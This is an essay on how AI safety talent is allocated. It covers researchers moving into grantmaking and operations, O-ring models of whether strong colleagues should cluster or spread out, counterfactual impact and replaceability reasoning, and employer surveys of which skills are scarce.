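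The same review contains evidence that researchers may have been needed even more. It draws on a 2017 survey of leaders in effective altruism, the movement that provided much of AI safety's early support. Across the needs of their own organisations and the wider community, they named generalist researchers 33 times and operations 23 times. Adding administrators, assistants and office managers raises the operations count to 39, so the ranking depends on what counts as operations. The figures are also old and cover many causes. The MATS interviews are better evidence about AI safety now, and they show that experienced researchers are scarce too.

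Being good at research doesn't make someone a good manager or political adviser. Zurek thinks a great researcher is unlikely to also be a great leader, because leaders need management and strategic skills that research may not teach. Mendel writes that some strong researchers who apply to be grantmakers look very good on paper but turn out to have disqualifying qualities. Zurek also suspects that researchers sometimes take over an organisation out of duty when it can't find a leader. The organisation may then have a poor manager and one fewer researcher, while outsiders see no vacancy.

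A move out of research can be hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours says moving from operations into research doesn't normally work. Someone with a research record would presumably find it easier to return, but after several years away she would have a lot to catch up on.

Some researchers can help with grantmaking without leaving their jobs. A critic of Coefficient Giving commented on Mendel's post that he had sent the foundation a list of about ten people he thought would make good grantmakers. Many didn't want to give up research or their other roles but were interested in distributing some of a funder's money alongside that work. This would use their technical judgement while taking them away from their other work much less.

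### Three people who moved

According to Open Philanthropy's profile of Jake Mendel, he researched interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, at Apollo Research before becoming a grantmaker in November 2024. He had spent most of his time on theoretical mathematics and set his own hours, but as a grantmaker he had a team, a manager and no plans to publish papers. After a year he recommended the job because it had been more useful and more enjoyable than he expected.

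A researcher named Jason Gross once asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should, and they say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. One of Mendel's colleagues thinks he obviously did far more for his research areas than he would have through direct work, and says he funded dozens of projects, many by people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. Mendel is now a senior program officer at Coefficient Giving.

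Both men were trying to recruit grantmakers when they wrote this. The number of projects is good evidence that Mendel changed what the foundation funded, but weaker evidence that AI became safer as a result. Nobody can know what he would have discovered if he had stayed at Apollo.

Kidd has a PhD in physics and was one of five participants in the first MATS programme. He gave the organisers suggestions for improving it, and they invited him to help run the next one. Since they left, he has run MATS with Christian Smith. He told Haimes that his research had involved less contact with people than he wanted, and he counts himself among the researchers who burned out. He also had relevant experience from running a university effective altruism group for three or four years.

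MATS has since grown to several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to the head of Coefficient Giving, whom Hazell quotes. Some of MATS's growth might have happened under other directors, since funding for the field also rose. But Kidd may have given up less than his PhD suggests, because someone who is unhappy in research is unlikely to do their best work there.

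These two accounts can't show how often such moves succeed. Both men enjoyed the change and want others to consider similar work, while a researcher who moved, did badly and went back has less reason to write about it. Neither went into government, where the obstacles are different. A fair test would follow everyone who left research and compare them with similar researchers who stayed.

Claire Short took part in MATS and then joined its staff as a research manager. She also founded Athena, a mentoring programme for women, which Kidd believed was not running when he spoke to Haimes. Kidd didn't say why she moved. According to him, relatively few MATS alumni have taken jobs of this kind, so even a complete record of their careers would contain few cases.

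## Should the strongest people work together or be spread out?

The examples so far have assumed that how much a person contributes in one post doesn't depend on who holds the others. But colleagues often change the value of each other's work, so it also matters who works with whom. A strong researcher might do the most good alongside other strong researchers, or on a team that would otherwise have none.

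### The O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models work that can fail in the same way. A product requires *n* tasks, with one worker on each, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the whole product. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that survives her task on average. Someone with a *q* of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and make the product worthless the other 5%, or might always leave it worth 95% of its full value. If workers make mistakes independently of each other, expected output is

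*E*(*y*) = *k*ᵅ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *n* × *B*,

where *k* is capital, α measures how strongly output depends on capital, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes.

In Kremer's model, workers' skills multiply. With two tasks, and leaving out capital and the constants, output is *y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂. Improving the first worker's skill raises output by *q*₂ times the improvement, so her skill is worth more beside a better colleague. Economists call this a positive cross-derivative, ∂²*y*/∂*q*₁∂*q*₂ > 0. Kremer also assumes that extra workers can't make up for low skill, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

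Suppose four people form two pairs, and each pair's project succeeds only if both members do their part. Two of the people do their part 90% of the time and the other two 50% of the time. If the two strong people work together, the expected number of successful projects is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.06. If each strong person works with a weak one, it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90. Replacing a weak partner with a strong one raises the chance that a project succeeds by 0.36 if the other member is strong, but only by 0.20 if the other member is weak. In Kremer's model, firms with skilled staff therefore bid the most for other skilled workers, and people end up working with others of the same ability.

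### When one success is enough

The best arrangement reverses if a project succeeds whenever either member does. The pair then fails only if both people fail, so output is *y* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ − *q*₁ × *q*₂. The cross-derivative is −1, so each person's skill adds less to output when their colleague is more skilled.

| What the project requires | Strong together, weak together | One strong and one weak in each pair |
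|---|---|---|
| Both people succeed | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| Either person succeeds | 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 |
| Nothing: contributions simply add up | 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 | 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8 |

In general, the strongest people should work together if better work by one raises the value of the other's work (complements), and spread out if it lowers that value (substitutes). Kremer gives the example of an aeroplane with a second pilot who takes over if the first one fails. These pilots are substitutes, so an airline should pair its best with its worst.

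The right choice gains 0.16 in both cases, which is the square of the difference between the success rates of 0.9 and 0.5. If the weaker pair succeeded 80% of the time, the gain would be only 0.01. An employer choosing among people of similar ability therefore has little reason to worry about how to group them, although the gain is larger in projects with more tasks.

### Support staff, deputies and jobs that tolerate mistakes

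Operations can be one of the tasks in an O-ring product. Suppose one research team would do 10 units of good if everything around it ran perfectly, and another would do 4. One operations manager preserves 90% of a team's value and a second preserves 60%. Putting the better manager with the better team gives 9 + 2.4 = 11.4 units, and the opposite pairing gives 6 + 3.6 = 9.6. Strong support is worth most to a strong team because it has more research to lose. Kremer thinks this may be why secretaries at investment banks and major law firms earn more than those at retail banks and local law offices.

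Even so, a good operations manager shouldn't always apply to the best institute. She would add only 0.5 units there if its next-best candidate would preserve 85% of the value, but 1.2 units at the weaker team if its next-best candidate would preserve 60%.

Poor support also makes research talent less valuable. Kremer imagines halving the skill of everyone in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, and so does the gain from greater skill in every other task. A researcher at an organisation with support this poor would get only a quarter of the usual benefit from becoming better at research.

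Some tasks affect the result more than others. Kremer points out that an orchestra may depend more on its violinist than on its cellist, so the second-best musician should sometimes play cello in the best orchestra and sometimes violin in the second-best. Similarly, the same four people could staff two projects, each with a leader and a deputy. If a project's output is the leader's skill multiplied by the square root of the deputy's, the deputy matters less. Total output is then 1.21 if the strong people work together and 1.27 if each leads a project with a weak deputy. The deputy at the strongest research group might therefore do more good by leading a weaker one, even though the strongest group would do worse without her.

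Other jobs tolerate mistakes. *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* (Jones, 2008) describes an economy with both O-ring jobs and "Foolproof" jobs, such as gardening, where two mediocre workers can replace one excellent worker. Someone with a *q* of 0.9 does 90% as much gardening as a perfect worker. Two such people on a two-task O-ring product achieve 81% of its full value, and ten on a ten-task product achieve 35%. Less skilled people therefore usually do Foolproof jobs.

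Many skilled people also do foolproof jobs. Foolproof work has diminishing returns, so an extra person is very useful when few people do it. Skilled workers move into it until they would earn the same in either kind of job. Jones imagines a Harvard law graduate in a rural town who handles about a third of the cases while a dozen lawyers from less prestigious schools share the rest. In AI safety, a strong researcher might do the most good by teaching an introductory course if too few other people are available.

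### The last stage of a project

Kremer also considers work done in stages rather than all at once, where people can notice a mistake and stop before they waste more effort. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. If the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A mistake at the last stage destroys all the earlier work, so the most skilled people belong there.

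For instance, suppose a report needs a draft and then a final revision, and a mistake in either makes it worthless. Twenty people succeed half the time and ten succeed 90% of the time. If the weaker people write the drafts, they produce 10 usable ones, which the stronger people turn into 9 good reports. If the stronger people write the drafts, they produce 9 usable ones, but 9 weaker people turn these into only 4.5 good reports. Even if the remaining 11 weaker people did both stages themselves, they would add fewer than 2 more.

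If people notice early mistakes in time, that is a reason to have the best reviewers check a safety evaluation just before a company relies on it to release a model. But in research, people often don't notice early mistakes in time. If a team picks a useless question and finds out a year later, a strong person would have helped more at the beginning. This may be one reason MATS Research puts so much weight on learning which questions to pursue.

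### Which safety work is which

Protecting an AI model from theft resembles the O-ring case, because an attacker needs only one weak point. So does a large experiment if a bug in the data, the training code or the analysis would invalidate the result. Looking for dangerous flaws in a model is more like having a second pilot, because only one person has to find each flaw. Separate attempts to solve the same problem are also substitutes if one solution is enough.

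Two strong people looking for the same flaw find it 99% of the time only if they fail independently. If they trained together and overlook the same things, the pair might do no better than one of them, at 90%. The total for keeping the strong people together would then fall from 1.74 to 1.65, which strengthens the case for spreading them out. Shared blind spots help when both people have to succeed. If the two always failed on the same occasions, the chance that both succeed would rise from 81% to 90%.

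Teaching can be a reason to group the strongest people together or to spread them out. Kremer suggests that academics may choose colleagues of similar ability partly because skilled people are better at teaching and learning from each other. But each senior safety researcher can mentor only a few juniors, and a second senior researcher adds little teaching to a team whose juniors already have a mentor.

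Suppose two organisations have three juniors each, and a junior does 1 unit of good with a mentor and 0.4 without. The juniors do 6 units in total if each organisation has one senior to mentor them, but 4.2 if both seniors are in the same organisation. If the seniors each do 3 units of their own research when they work apart, working together would have to make them 30% more productive to make up the difference.

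That loss disappears if the unmentored juniors can move to where the seniors are. So the shortage of mentors is a reason to spread senior people across institutions whose juniors have to stay, such as a government institute that needs its own experts.

### Scientists who lost a star collaborator

It is hard to measure how much strong colleagues help, because strong scientists tend to choose each other. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) avoided this problem by studying the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After a star's death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5% to 8% on average, and the decline lasted.

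The study followed 8,220 co-authors, according to MIT News, which reported an early estimate of 5% to 10% for the effect. The criteria for a star included funding, citations and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. The study is good evidence that stars make their collaborators more productive, because an unexpected death has little to do with how well a collaborator's own research is going. The effect is much smaller than the 30% in the mentoring example, but the two aren't directly comparable, since most of these scientists probably had other co-authors and many were already established.

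Clustering also requires strong collaborators to gain more from working with a star than weak ones do. If a star adds the same amount to everyone's output, it doesn't matter who works with the star. We can't tell from an average decline in output whether strong collaborators gain more. They would if the gain were a fixed percentage, because 6% of ten papers is more than 6% of two. But strong scientists might gain a smaller percentage, since they can manage better alone.

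The decline was sharper for collaborators whose research overlapped more with the star's. Azoulay and colleagues found that differences in subject limited the benefit more than physical or social distance did. Safety researchers may therefore get much of the benefit from a strong peer who works on the same problem for a different employer, at least when they can share their results. An AI company's confidential work would help outsiders less.

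Stars can also hold other people back. A later analysis compared the subfields of 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died early with similar subfields. After a star died, people who hadn't been active in the subfield published more papers in it, and these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist. A cluster of famous safety researchers could discourage people with different ideas in the same way. But biomedicine is much older and larger than AI safety, so neither result shows how large the effects would be in AI safety.

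### Where safety researchers work

In the 2025 count of about 1,100 people in AI safety, roughly 620 were at technical organisations. About 90 of these worked for four AI companies: Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and Meta (5). Universities had about 130 and government bodies about 50, nearly all at the UK AI Security Institute. The remaining 350 or so were at nonprofits and start-ups. Governments employed a larger share of the non-technical staff, with about 85 of 490 people at the European AI Office and the British and American institutes.

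The company figures are probably too low, since Olson's guess implied a few hundred people. If the companies had 300 people instead of 90, their share of the technical staff would be over a third instead of about 15%. Neither share shows where the strongest people are, since the companies could employ 15% of all researchers but half of the best ones.

Judging by conference papers, a lot of safety research happens outside the field's own organisations. A 2026 tally used a language model to classify papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 and counted 2,328 as safety research. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did, though the list of organisations was incomplete. Google DeepMind staff helped write 107 of the papers over the whole period, compared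 with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. These counts don't show which company has the most safety talent, because much safety research never appears at these conferences.

### One safe company or several

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, a forum post from around 2024, Mark Xu argued that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind because it had plenty of talent and its own computers, and so might build the most capable models. Anthropic rented its computers and could lose access to them. Xu thought that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to do safety research, and that this could attract more people than was best for the community. He had also heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, but had no first-hand evidence of this.

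One reader replied that the answer depends on whether safety at an AI company is an O-ring process or a "swiss-cheese" process. In a swiss-cheese process, several layers of protection each have holes, and harm occurs only if something gets through every layer. It also matters whether every company has to be safe or one is enough. The next table gives the chance of a good outcome if the four people from the earlier example work at two companies, two at each.

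| What a good outcome requires | Strong people at one company | One strong person at each |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds, at both companies | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Every task succeeds, at one company or the other | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| One layer holds, at both companies | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| One layer holds, at one company or the other | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Clustering is better only in the second row. Another reader held a view close to that one, hoping to make Anthropic "the one actually good scaling lab" and considering Google DeepMind too hard to change, but found it difficult to explain why one good company would help. Such a company might develop methods that others adopt, but it can't by itself stop a careless competitor from releasing something dangerous. If both companies have to be safe, the table shows no advantage to clustering, and spreading people out is better wherever layers of protection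 can compensate for each other.

The table leaves out differences between the companies. In several replies, people argued that a researcher might achieve more at Anthropic, because it had more strong colleagues to learn from, probably provided more computing power per researcher, and was small enough for one person to influence. Some of the support for Xu came from Google DeepMind's safety staff, who were also inviting readers to join them.

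One reply pointed out that safety research is useful wherever people do it, as long as they publish it. That seems right, so people who mainly publish research can go where they are most productive. But someone who wants to check a company's unreleased models, or persuade its managers to delay a release, usually has to work for that company. These jobs are a stronger reason to spread people out than published research is.

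Xu thought the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind mattered less than whether to work for a leading AI company at all. Government institutes and independent research groups also need strong people, and he warned that the public might distrust company staff after an AI disaster, even those who had tried to prevent it. Another reader replied that several researchers had already moved successfully from AI companies to nonprofits or government. Xu answered that he was worried about future attitudes, for which those careers are weak evidence.

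The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice when he left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he accepted that Anthropic might already employ too much of the community's safety talent. He worried that people there would come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and that the community would depend too heavily on one organisation. He went anyway because he thought he could do this work notably better at Anthropic and because he would have more colleagues with similar concerns.

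He also tried to limit the risks to his independence. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear he speaks only for himself. He planned to stay in touch with people who hold different views and to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. These precautions make it easier for one employee to disagree with the company, but they don't add a safety researcher to a government institute or a competitor.

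## How should a person count what others will do in response?

A strong researcher who takes a job at an AI company usually keeps somebody else out of it. That person takes another job and may keep a third person out of that one. To know how much good she adds by accepting, she has to count what the others do instead. Writers in effective altruism have disagreed about how to do this since at least 2012, and 80,000 Hours has changed its advice.

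### "Someone else would do it"

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) illustrates the original argument with Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, a slightly less efficient doctor would take the post and save perhaps nine. Sophie would therefore add one life a week. If she instead took a lucrative job and donated most of her salary, nearly all the donations would be additional, because whoever had that job in her place would probably give away very little.

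This argument relies on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the job about as well if a person declined it. MacAskill conceded in a footnote that replacement can be much more complex, but said this didn't affect the basic philosophical point. It does, however, change the calculation people need to make when choosing jobs. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) had already criticised the "Simple Analysis" for stopping at the first replacement, when there is really a chain of them.

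In its early days, 80,000 Hours still sometimes presented the simple version. Some readers used it to excuse harmful jobs, since somebody else would do the harm anyway, and others used it to dismiss good ones. In 2015 the organisation apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, because it feared that it had put people off high-impact jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. According to the article, the argument shows that people add less than they appear to, but not how much less, so what they add can still be large.

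### What happens to the other candidate

Crediting Sophie with all ten lives is a mistake because another doctor would have filled her post, but crediting her with one leaves out what that doctor does instead. Todd criticized this second mistake in 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* in 2016, and at greater length in 2018. He called it single-player thinking because it treats everyone else's actions as fixed, when thousands of people in the same community are adjusting their plans to each other's.

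The 2018 article, from 80,000 Hours, gives a rough formula for someone who takes an opportunity:

impact = value of the opportunity − the part that would have happened anyway + value of what the displaced person does instead.

Suppose the other doctor goes to a clinic that would otherwise have had nobody, and saves eight lives a week. Sophie then adds 10 − 9 + 8 = 9 lives a week. If he goes into cosmetic surgery instead, she adds about one, as MacAskill said. The two corrections tend to offset each other, because the more likely somebody else was to fill the post, the more likely Sophie is to free that person for other work.

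The displaced person may also displace someone. Suppose a community has one post each in research, policy and field-building, and Amy is deciding whether to apply for one. Without her, Bob would take the research post, Fay would take the policy post, and nobody would take the field-building post.

| What happens | Research | Policy | Field-building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy works elsewhere | Bob, 8 | Fay, 5 | Empty | 13 |
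| Amy takes field-building | Bob, 8 | Fay, 5 | Amy, 4 | 17 |
| Amy takes research, and Bob and Fay each move along | Amy, 10 | Bob, 7 | Fay, 4 | 21 |
| Amy takes research, and Bob leaves the field | Amy, 10 | Fay, 5 | Empty | 15 |

By the simple argument, Amy would choose field-building, where she would add 4 units, over research, where she would add 2 because she is that much better than Bob. But if Bob moves to the policy post and Fay moves to a post that would have stayed empty, Amy adds 8 units by taking the research post: 2 in research, 2 in policy (where Bob is better than Fay) and 4 in Fay's new post. The simple argument gives the right answer only if Bob is likely to leave the field. Amy should take the research post if there is more than a one-in-three chance that Bob and Fay make these moves.

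According to Todd (2017), such a chain can end when somebody takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, as Fay does, or when it reaches the best opportunity that nobody had yet taken. In the second case, Amy adds one person at the margin of the community even if she is fully replaceable, and the people in between may move to jobs that suit them better.

Refusing a job can also start a chain of staff changes. When 80,000 Hours was hiring a researcher, several candidates didn't join because they worried that they were replaceable. Rob Wiblin took the job and left his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague then spent half his time filling that gap, which took him away from the Global Priorities Project, so it had to look for a new director. Wiblin was probably better than the candidates who dropped out, so their decision may not have been wrong.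 But 80,000 Hours pointed out that they hadn't accounted for two disruptive staff changes.

Amy may also displace different people depending on which job she chooses. In another case from 80,000 Hours, person B takes the second job if A takes the first, but person C takes the first job if A takes the second. A then has to compare the outcome where she takes the first job and B takes the second with the outcome where she takes the second and C takes the first. If she compared herself only with B, she would leave out C, who would replace her in the first job.

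### How many posts one more person creates

Fay's post existed but was vacant. In other cases, an employer creates a post because an extra candidate is available. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) asks how many more jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person becomes willing to do them.

A person who enters a competitive labour market adds between zero and one job. The newcomer pushes the wage down slightly, so employers create some jobs and some other workers leave. If a one-dollar fall in the wage would make employers create *d* jobs and make *s* workers leave, the newcomer adds *d*/(*d* + *s*) jobs, or half a job if employers and workers respond equally. The figure is probably less than half in banking and consultancy, because people can easily take their skills elsewhere. It may be more than half in charities, because people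 who strongly want to work there are less likely to leave when pay falls. These are informed guesses, since economists have measured such responses in very few individual industries.

Some employers don't resemble this market. If a regulator fixes the number of training places for barristers, an extra applicant doesn't add a place. Threshold hiring is the other extreme, where an organisation takes everybody above a certain standard and raises the money to pay them. Each person who meets the standard then adds close to one job.

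AI safety employers vary widely in how much one more good applicant increases the number of people they hire. A fellowship with a set number of places for its next cohort won't add a place because another good person applies. Coefficient Giving had no other candidate when it hired Jake Mendel, so he probably added almost a whole grantmaker. A person's effect on the size of the workforce can also change during their career. 80,000 Hours notes that entering medical school in Britain doesn't change the number of doctors who train, while a qualified doctor who leaves the profession can reduce the number who practise. Declining a safety fellowship likewise passes the place to the next applicant, but if someone leaves the field after finishing one, the field may lose a researcher.

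### Will Dave move?

In the earlier example, Carlie belonged in outreach and Dave in research. Suppose Dave already holds the only outreach post, and the only research post is vacant. Carlie has to decide whether to take the research post or try for Dave's.

| What happens | Outreach | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie takes research | Dave, 4 | Carlie, 2 | 6 |
| Carlie seeks outreach and Dave moves to research | Carlie, 7 | Dave, 1 | 8 |
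| Carlie seeks outreach, Dave stays and she has no post | Dave, 4 | Empty | 4 |
| Carlie seeks outreach, the employer picks her and Dave has no post | Carlie, 7 | Empty | 7 |

Responsiveness is how likely others are to change their plans in reply to one person's choice. If *p* is the chance that Dave moves to research, and he otherwise keeps his job, Carlie should try for outreach when

8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 6,

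which means when *p* is greater than one half.

The employer may also prefer Carlie whether or not Dave has somewhere to go. The total is then 7 even if he ends up with no post, which is more than 6. Let *q* be the chance that Carlie gets the outreach post, and *r* the chance that Dave then takes the research post. She should try when *q* is greater than 2/(3 + *r*). This threshold is one half if Dave is certain to take the research post and two-thirds if he is certain not to. Whether Carlie can get the outreach post therefore matters more than what Dave does afterwards. But few employers would dismiss a competent person because a better one had applied, so *q* is probably low unless Dave is willing to go.

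The total of 4 assumes that Carlie gives up the research post if she tries for outreach. If she can apply, fail and still do a full year of research, she loses nothing by trying. If the attempt takes half a year away from her research, the total after a failure is 5, and trying is worthwhile if her chance of success is more than one in three. This supports West's advice to apply and let the employer choose, at least where applications are quick.

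Dave may also take a while to move. Over five years, Carlie and Dave would achieve 30 units if she did research throughout. If she waits *t* years without a post before he moves, they achieve 4*t* + 8(5 − *t*), which is more than 30 only if she waits less than two and a half years. 80,000 Hours says that communities often look unresponsive in the short term, but that people eventually learn which roles need filling. Responsiveness depends on how well that information spreads, how willing people are to act on it and how much they agree about what is most valuable. For example, Dave won't move if he has never heard of the research post, prefers his present work or thinks the research is useless.

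### When single-player reasoning is correct

Carlie is right to treat other people's choices as fixed if Dave won't move. A donor is right to do the same when the other donors give out of an emotional connection to a charity, because they won't change their gifts in response to hers. She can then look for the best opportunity they have left unfunded.

Single-player reasoning is also correct when the displaced person's next job has little effect on the shared goal. If a safety researcher takes an accounting job at an institute, the accountant she displaces will probably work for some other business. She can compare her work in the job with what his would have been and ignore where he goes. If nobody else would have taken the job, she can count the full value of her work there.

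Between these cases, people have to estimate how others will respond. A community may be so far from its ideal division of people that nobody should act as though the others were about to adopt it. Amy's threshold of one in three and Carlie's of one half come from invented figures, but anyone with rough estimates of the totals can work out their own threshold the same way.

### The portfolio approach

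For responsive communities, 80,000 Hours recommends the portfolio approach, in which each person tries to move the community towards its best allocation. Nobody can fully work out that allocation for thousands of people, so the 2018 article offers rules of thumb.

People should specialise more. A single-player thinker has a reason to stay flexible and take whatever others leave undone, but if everyone does this, the community has plenty of generalists, such as management consultants, and few experts. 80,000 Hours admits it contributed to this by promoting skills that are useful in many careers. It now tentatively suggests that people be willing to spend several more years learning a specialism than they otherwise would. Greg Lewis, a doctor, thought the risks from AI might be more pressing than those from pandemics, but he chose to work on biological risks, partly because few others in the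 community had medical training.

People should also spread out across problems, because work on any one problem has diminishing returns. For effective altruism as a whole, 80,000 Hours guessed that 40% of people should work on the most effective problem, 23% on the next one or two, 12% on research into which problems matter most, 15% on neglected problems that might become priorities, and 10% on work with a high chance of success. It warned that each figure could easily be ten points out. An individual will find it more useful to ask, as 80,000 Hours suggests, which opportunity other people are neglecting most among those good enough for the community to take up.

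Sharing information is worth more in a community, because other people can act on it. Suppose Amy spends a year trying an unfamiliar kind of job, does 1 unit less good as a result, and learns something that lets anyone who uses it do 0.2 units more. If only she uses it, she loses more than she gains. If ten colleagues use it too, the total gain is 2.2 units. At least five of them must use it for the gain to exceed the loss, so this advice also depends on how responsive others are. 80,000 Hours thought a community should put 5% to 30% of its resources, or 150 to 900 people out of 3,000, into gaining information, and guessed that the actual share was lower.

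### Counting credit

In an earlier calculation, a researcher added 4 units by running an organisation's operations for a year, because five others could then join it. Each of those five added 0.8 units by joining. If all six people report what would have been lost without them, their reports add up to 8 units, although the group gained only 4.

Individual counterfactual impacts can add up to more than people achieved together, even when each is calculated correctly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two people who find somebody drowning. One performs CPR while the other calls an ambulance, and the victim would have died if either had not helped. Each has a counterfactual impact of one life saved, but together they saved only one life. Individual impacts can also add up to too little. If two groups would each have run the same campaign had the other not done so, neither had any counterfactual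 impact, even though the campaign happened.

People can overspend if they add up these impacts to decide what to fund. 80,000 Hours imagines that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, does some research, and The Life You Can Save promotes it. Each spends $6. Together they raise $10 in donations, and they would have raised nothing if either had been missing. Each can therefore say that it raised $10 for $6, but donors who fund both on that basis pay $12 to raise $10.

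The same thing can happen with careers. Suppose that each of the five recruits would have achieved 0.6 units elsewhere, instead of the 0.2 assumed before, and that the head of operations still gives up 3 units of her own research. If she claims all 5 units of the recruits' work as her impact, her move looks worthwhile. Each recruit also moves, because 1 unit is more than 0.6. Together, the six people give up 6 units to produce 5.

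80,000 Hours recommends treating people or groups whose choices depend on each other as a single entity, and comparing their joint results with their joint costs. In the example of GiveWell and The Life You Can Save, the two together raise $10 at a cost of $12, so a donor should fund neither. But costs count only if they depend on a decision that is still open. If GiveWell has already done its research, spending $6 on promotion that raises $10 is worthwhile.

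In 2016 80,000 Hours proposed dividing credit roughly in proportion to how good each person is at the work. By 2018 it had found no entirely satisfactory rule. Dividing credit by how much each group spent, for example, would reward waste. 80,000 Hours also mentioned Shapley values, a method from game theory, but had not evaluated them. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. If two groups are both needed to raise $10, whichever joins first adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each gets $5. If either group could have raised the money alone, the first adds $10 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets $5. The shares always add up to the total, so the groups together never count too much or too little.

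Shapley values have other faults. If The Life You Can Save described itself as two teams, both of them necessary, its combined share would rise from $5 to $6.67. And a donor who compared the organization's $5 share with the promotion's $6 cost would refuse to pay for the promotion even after GiveWell had finished the research. Shares of credit can help divide a reward, but someone choosing between jobs should compare the total good that would result from each choice. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* likewise says that what matters is that more good gets done, whoever does it.

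### Do groups have to be agents?

The portfolio approach treats a community almost as if it were one person making a plan. Some critics think effective altruism should go further. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, reviewing a book by MacAskill, called the movement "profoundly individualistic" and argued that by starting from the individual, it avoids proposing a different vision of society. The philosopher Jeff McMahan replied that he is neither a community nor a state and can determine only what he himself will do.

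In her conference talk *Doing good together: Collectivism vs. coordination*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017) distinguishes two claims. Collectivism is the view that we have to think of groups as agents in their own right, because often no individual makes any difference while the group makes a large one. The coordination claim is only that individuals should consider actions that involve working with other people. Greaves accepts the coordination claim and rejects collectivism. She also thinks McMahan's reply concedes too much, because it doesn't challenge the idea that individual reasoning would overlook the case for political change.

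Greaves's argument uses a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Most shoppers who buy a chicken cause no extra deaths, but a shopper who doesn't know how many others will buy one has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering the next order. The purchase therefore causes 1/25 × 25 = 1 expected death, the same as asking a farmer to kill the bird. The same reasoning applies to joining a protest march, since nobody knows exactly how large a crowd has to be to change a government's mind. Greaves allows an exception if every shopper knows that exactly 578 others are buying chickens. Each could then be certain of making no difference, although together they would cause hundreds of deaths. She considers this case completely implausible as a model of political reform.

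Carlie and Dave could be closer to that exception. Suppose she is in research, he is in outreach and each is sure that the other will stay. The total is 6. If Carlie alone gives up her post to seek his, it falls to 4, and if Dave alone moves to research, where a second person adds nothing, it falls to 2. Each does best to stay, although a swap would bring the total to 8. Greaves's coordination claim covers this case, because Carlie can ask Dave to swap. The expected value of asking depends on how likely he is to agree, and she can assess it as her own act without regarding the two of them as a single agent.

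Other collectivists make a claim about duty that this argument doesn't rebut. In *Beyond individualism*, Collins (2019) argues that groups such as states can have moral duties, and that these give their members duties of their own. A citizen might then have a duty, as a member of a state, to do one thing even if another would do more good. The two philosophers have similar views on coordination, though, since Collins also thinks individuals have a duty to signal that they are willing to coordinate. Dave could do that by telling Carlie he would take the research post if she applied for his.

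## What do surveys of AI safety employers say is scarce?

Carlie and Dave can agree to swap because each knows which posts exist and how well the other would do in them. In a field of a few thousand people, nobody knows that about everyone else, and there are no prices to supply the missing information. Several organisations have therefore run talent surveys, asking employers which skills they lack or value. The answers are the nearest thing AI safety has to published slot prices, but they are opinions, and each survey covers fewer than 40 people or organisations.

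### Plenty of juniors, few supervisors

The most detailed recent evidence comes from 23 interviews with employers, which John Teichman carried out for MATS Research in late 2025. MATS picked the employers from its own knowledge of the field and included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Teichman analysed the interviews himself and reports his overall impressions, so he almost never says how many people held each view.

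The main shortage he found was of senior researchers who can supervise juniors, which is why employers want people who can work alone from the start. Hiring the wrong person is a serious problem when nobody has time to correct them. Employers therefore trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

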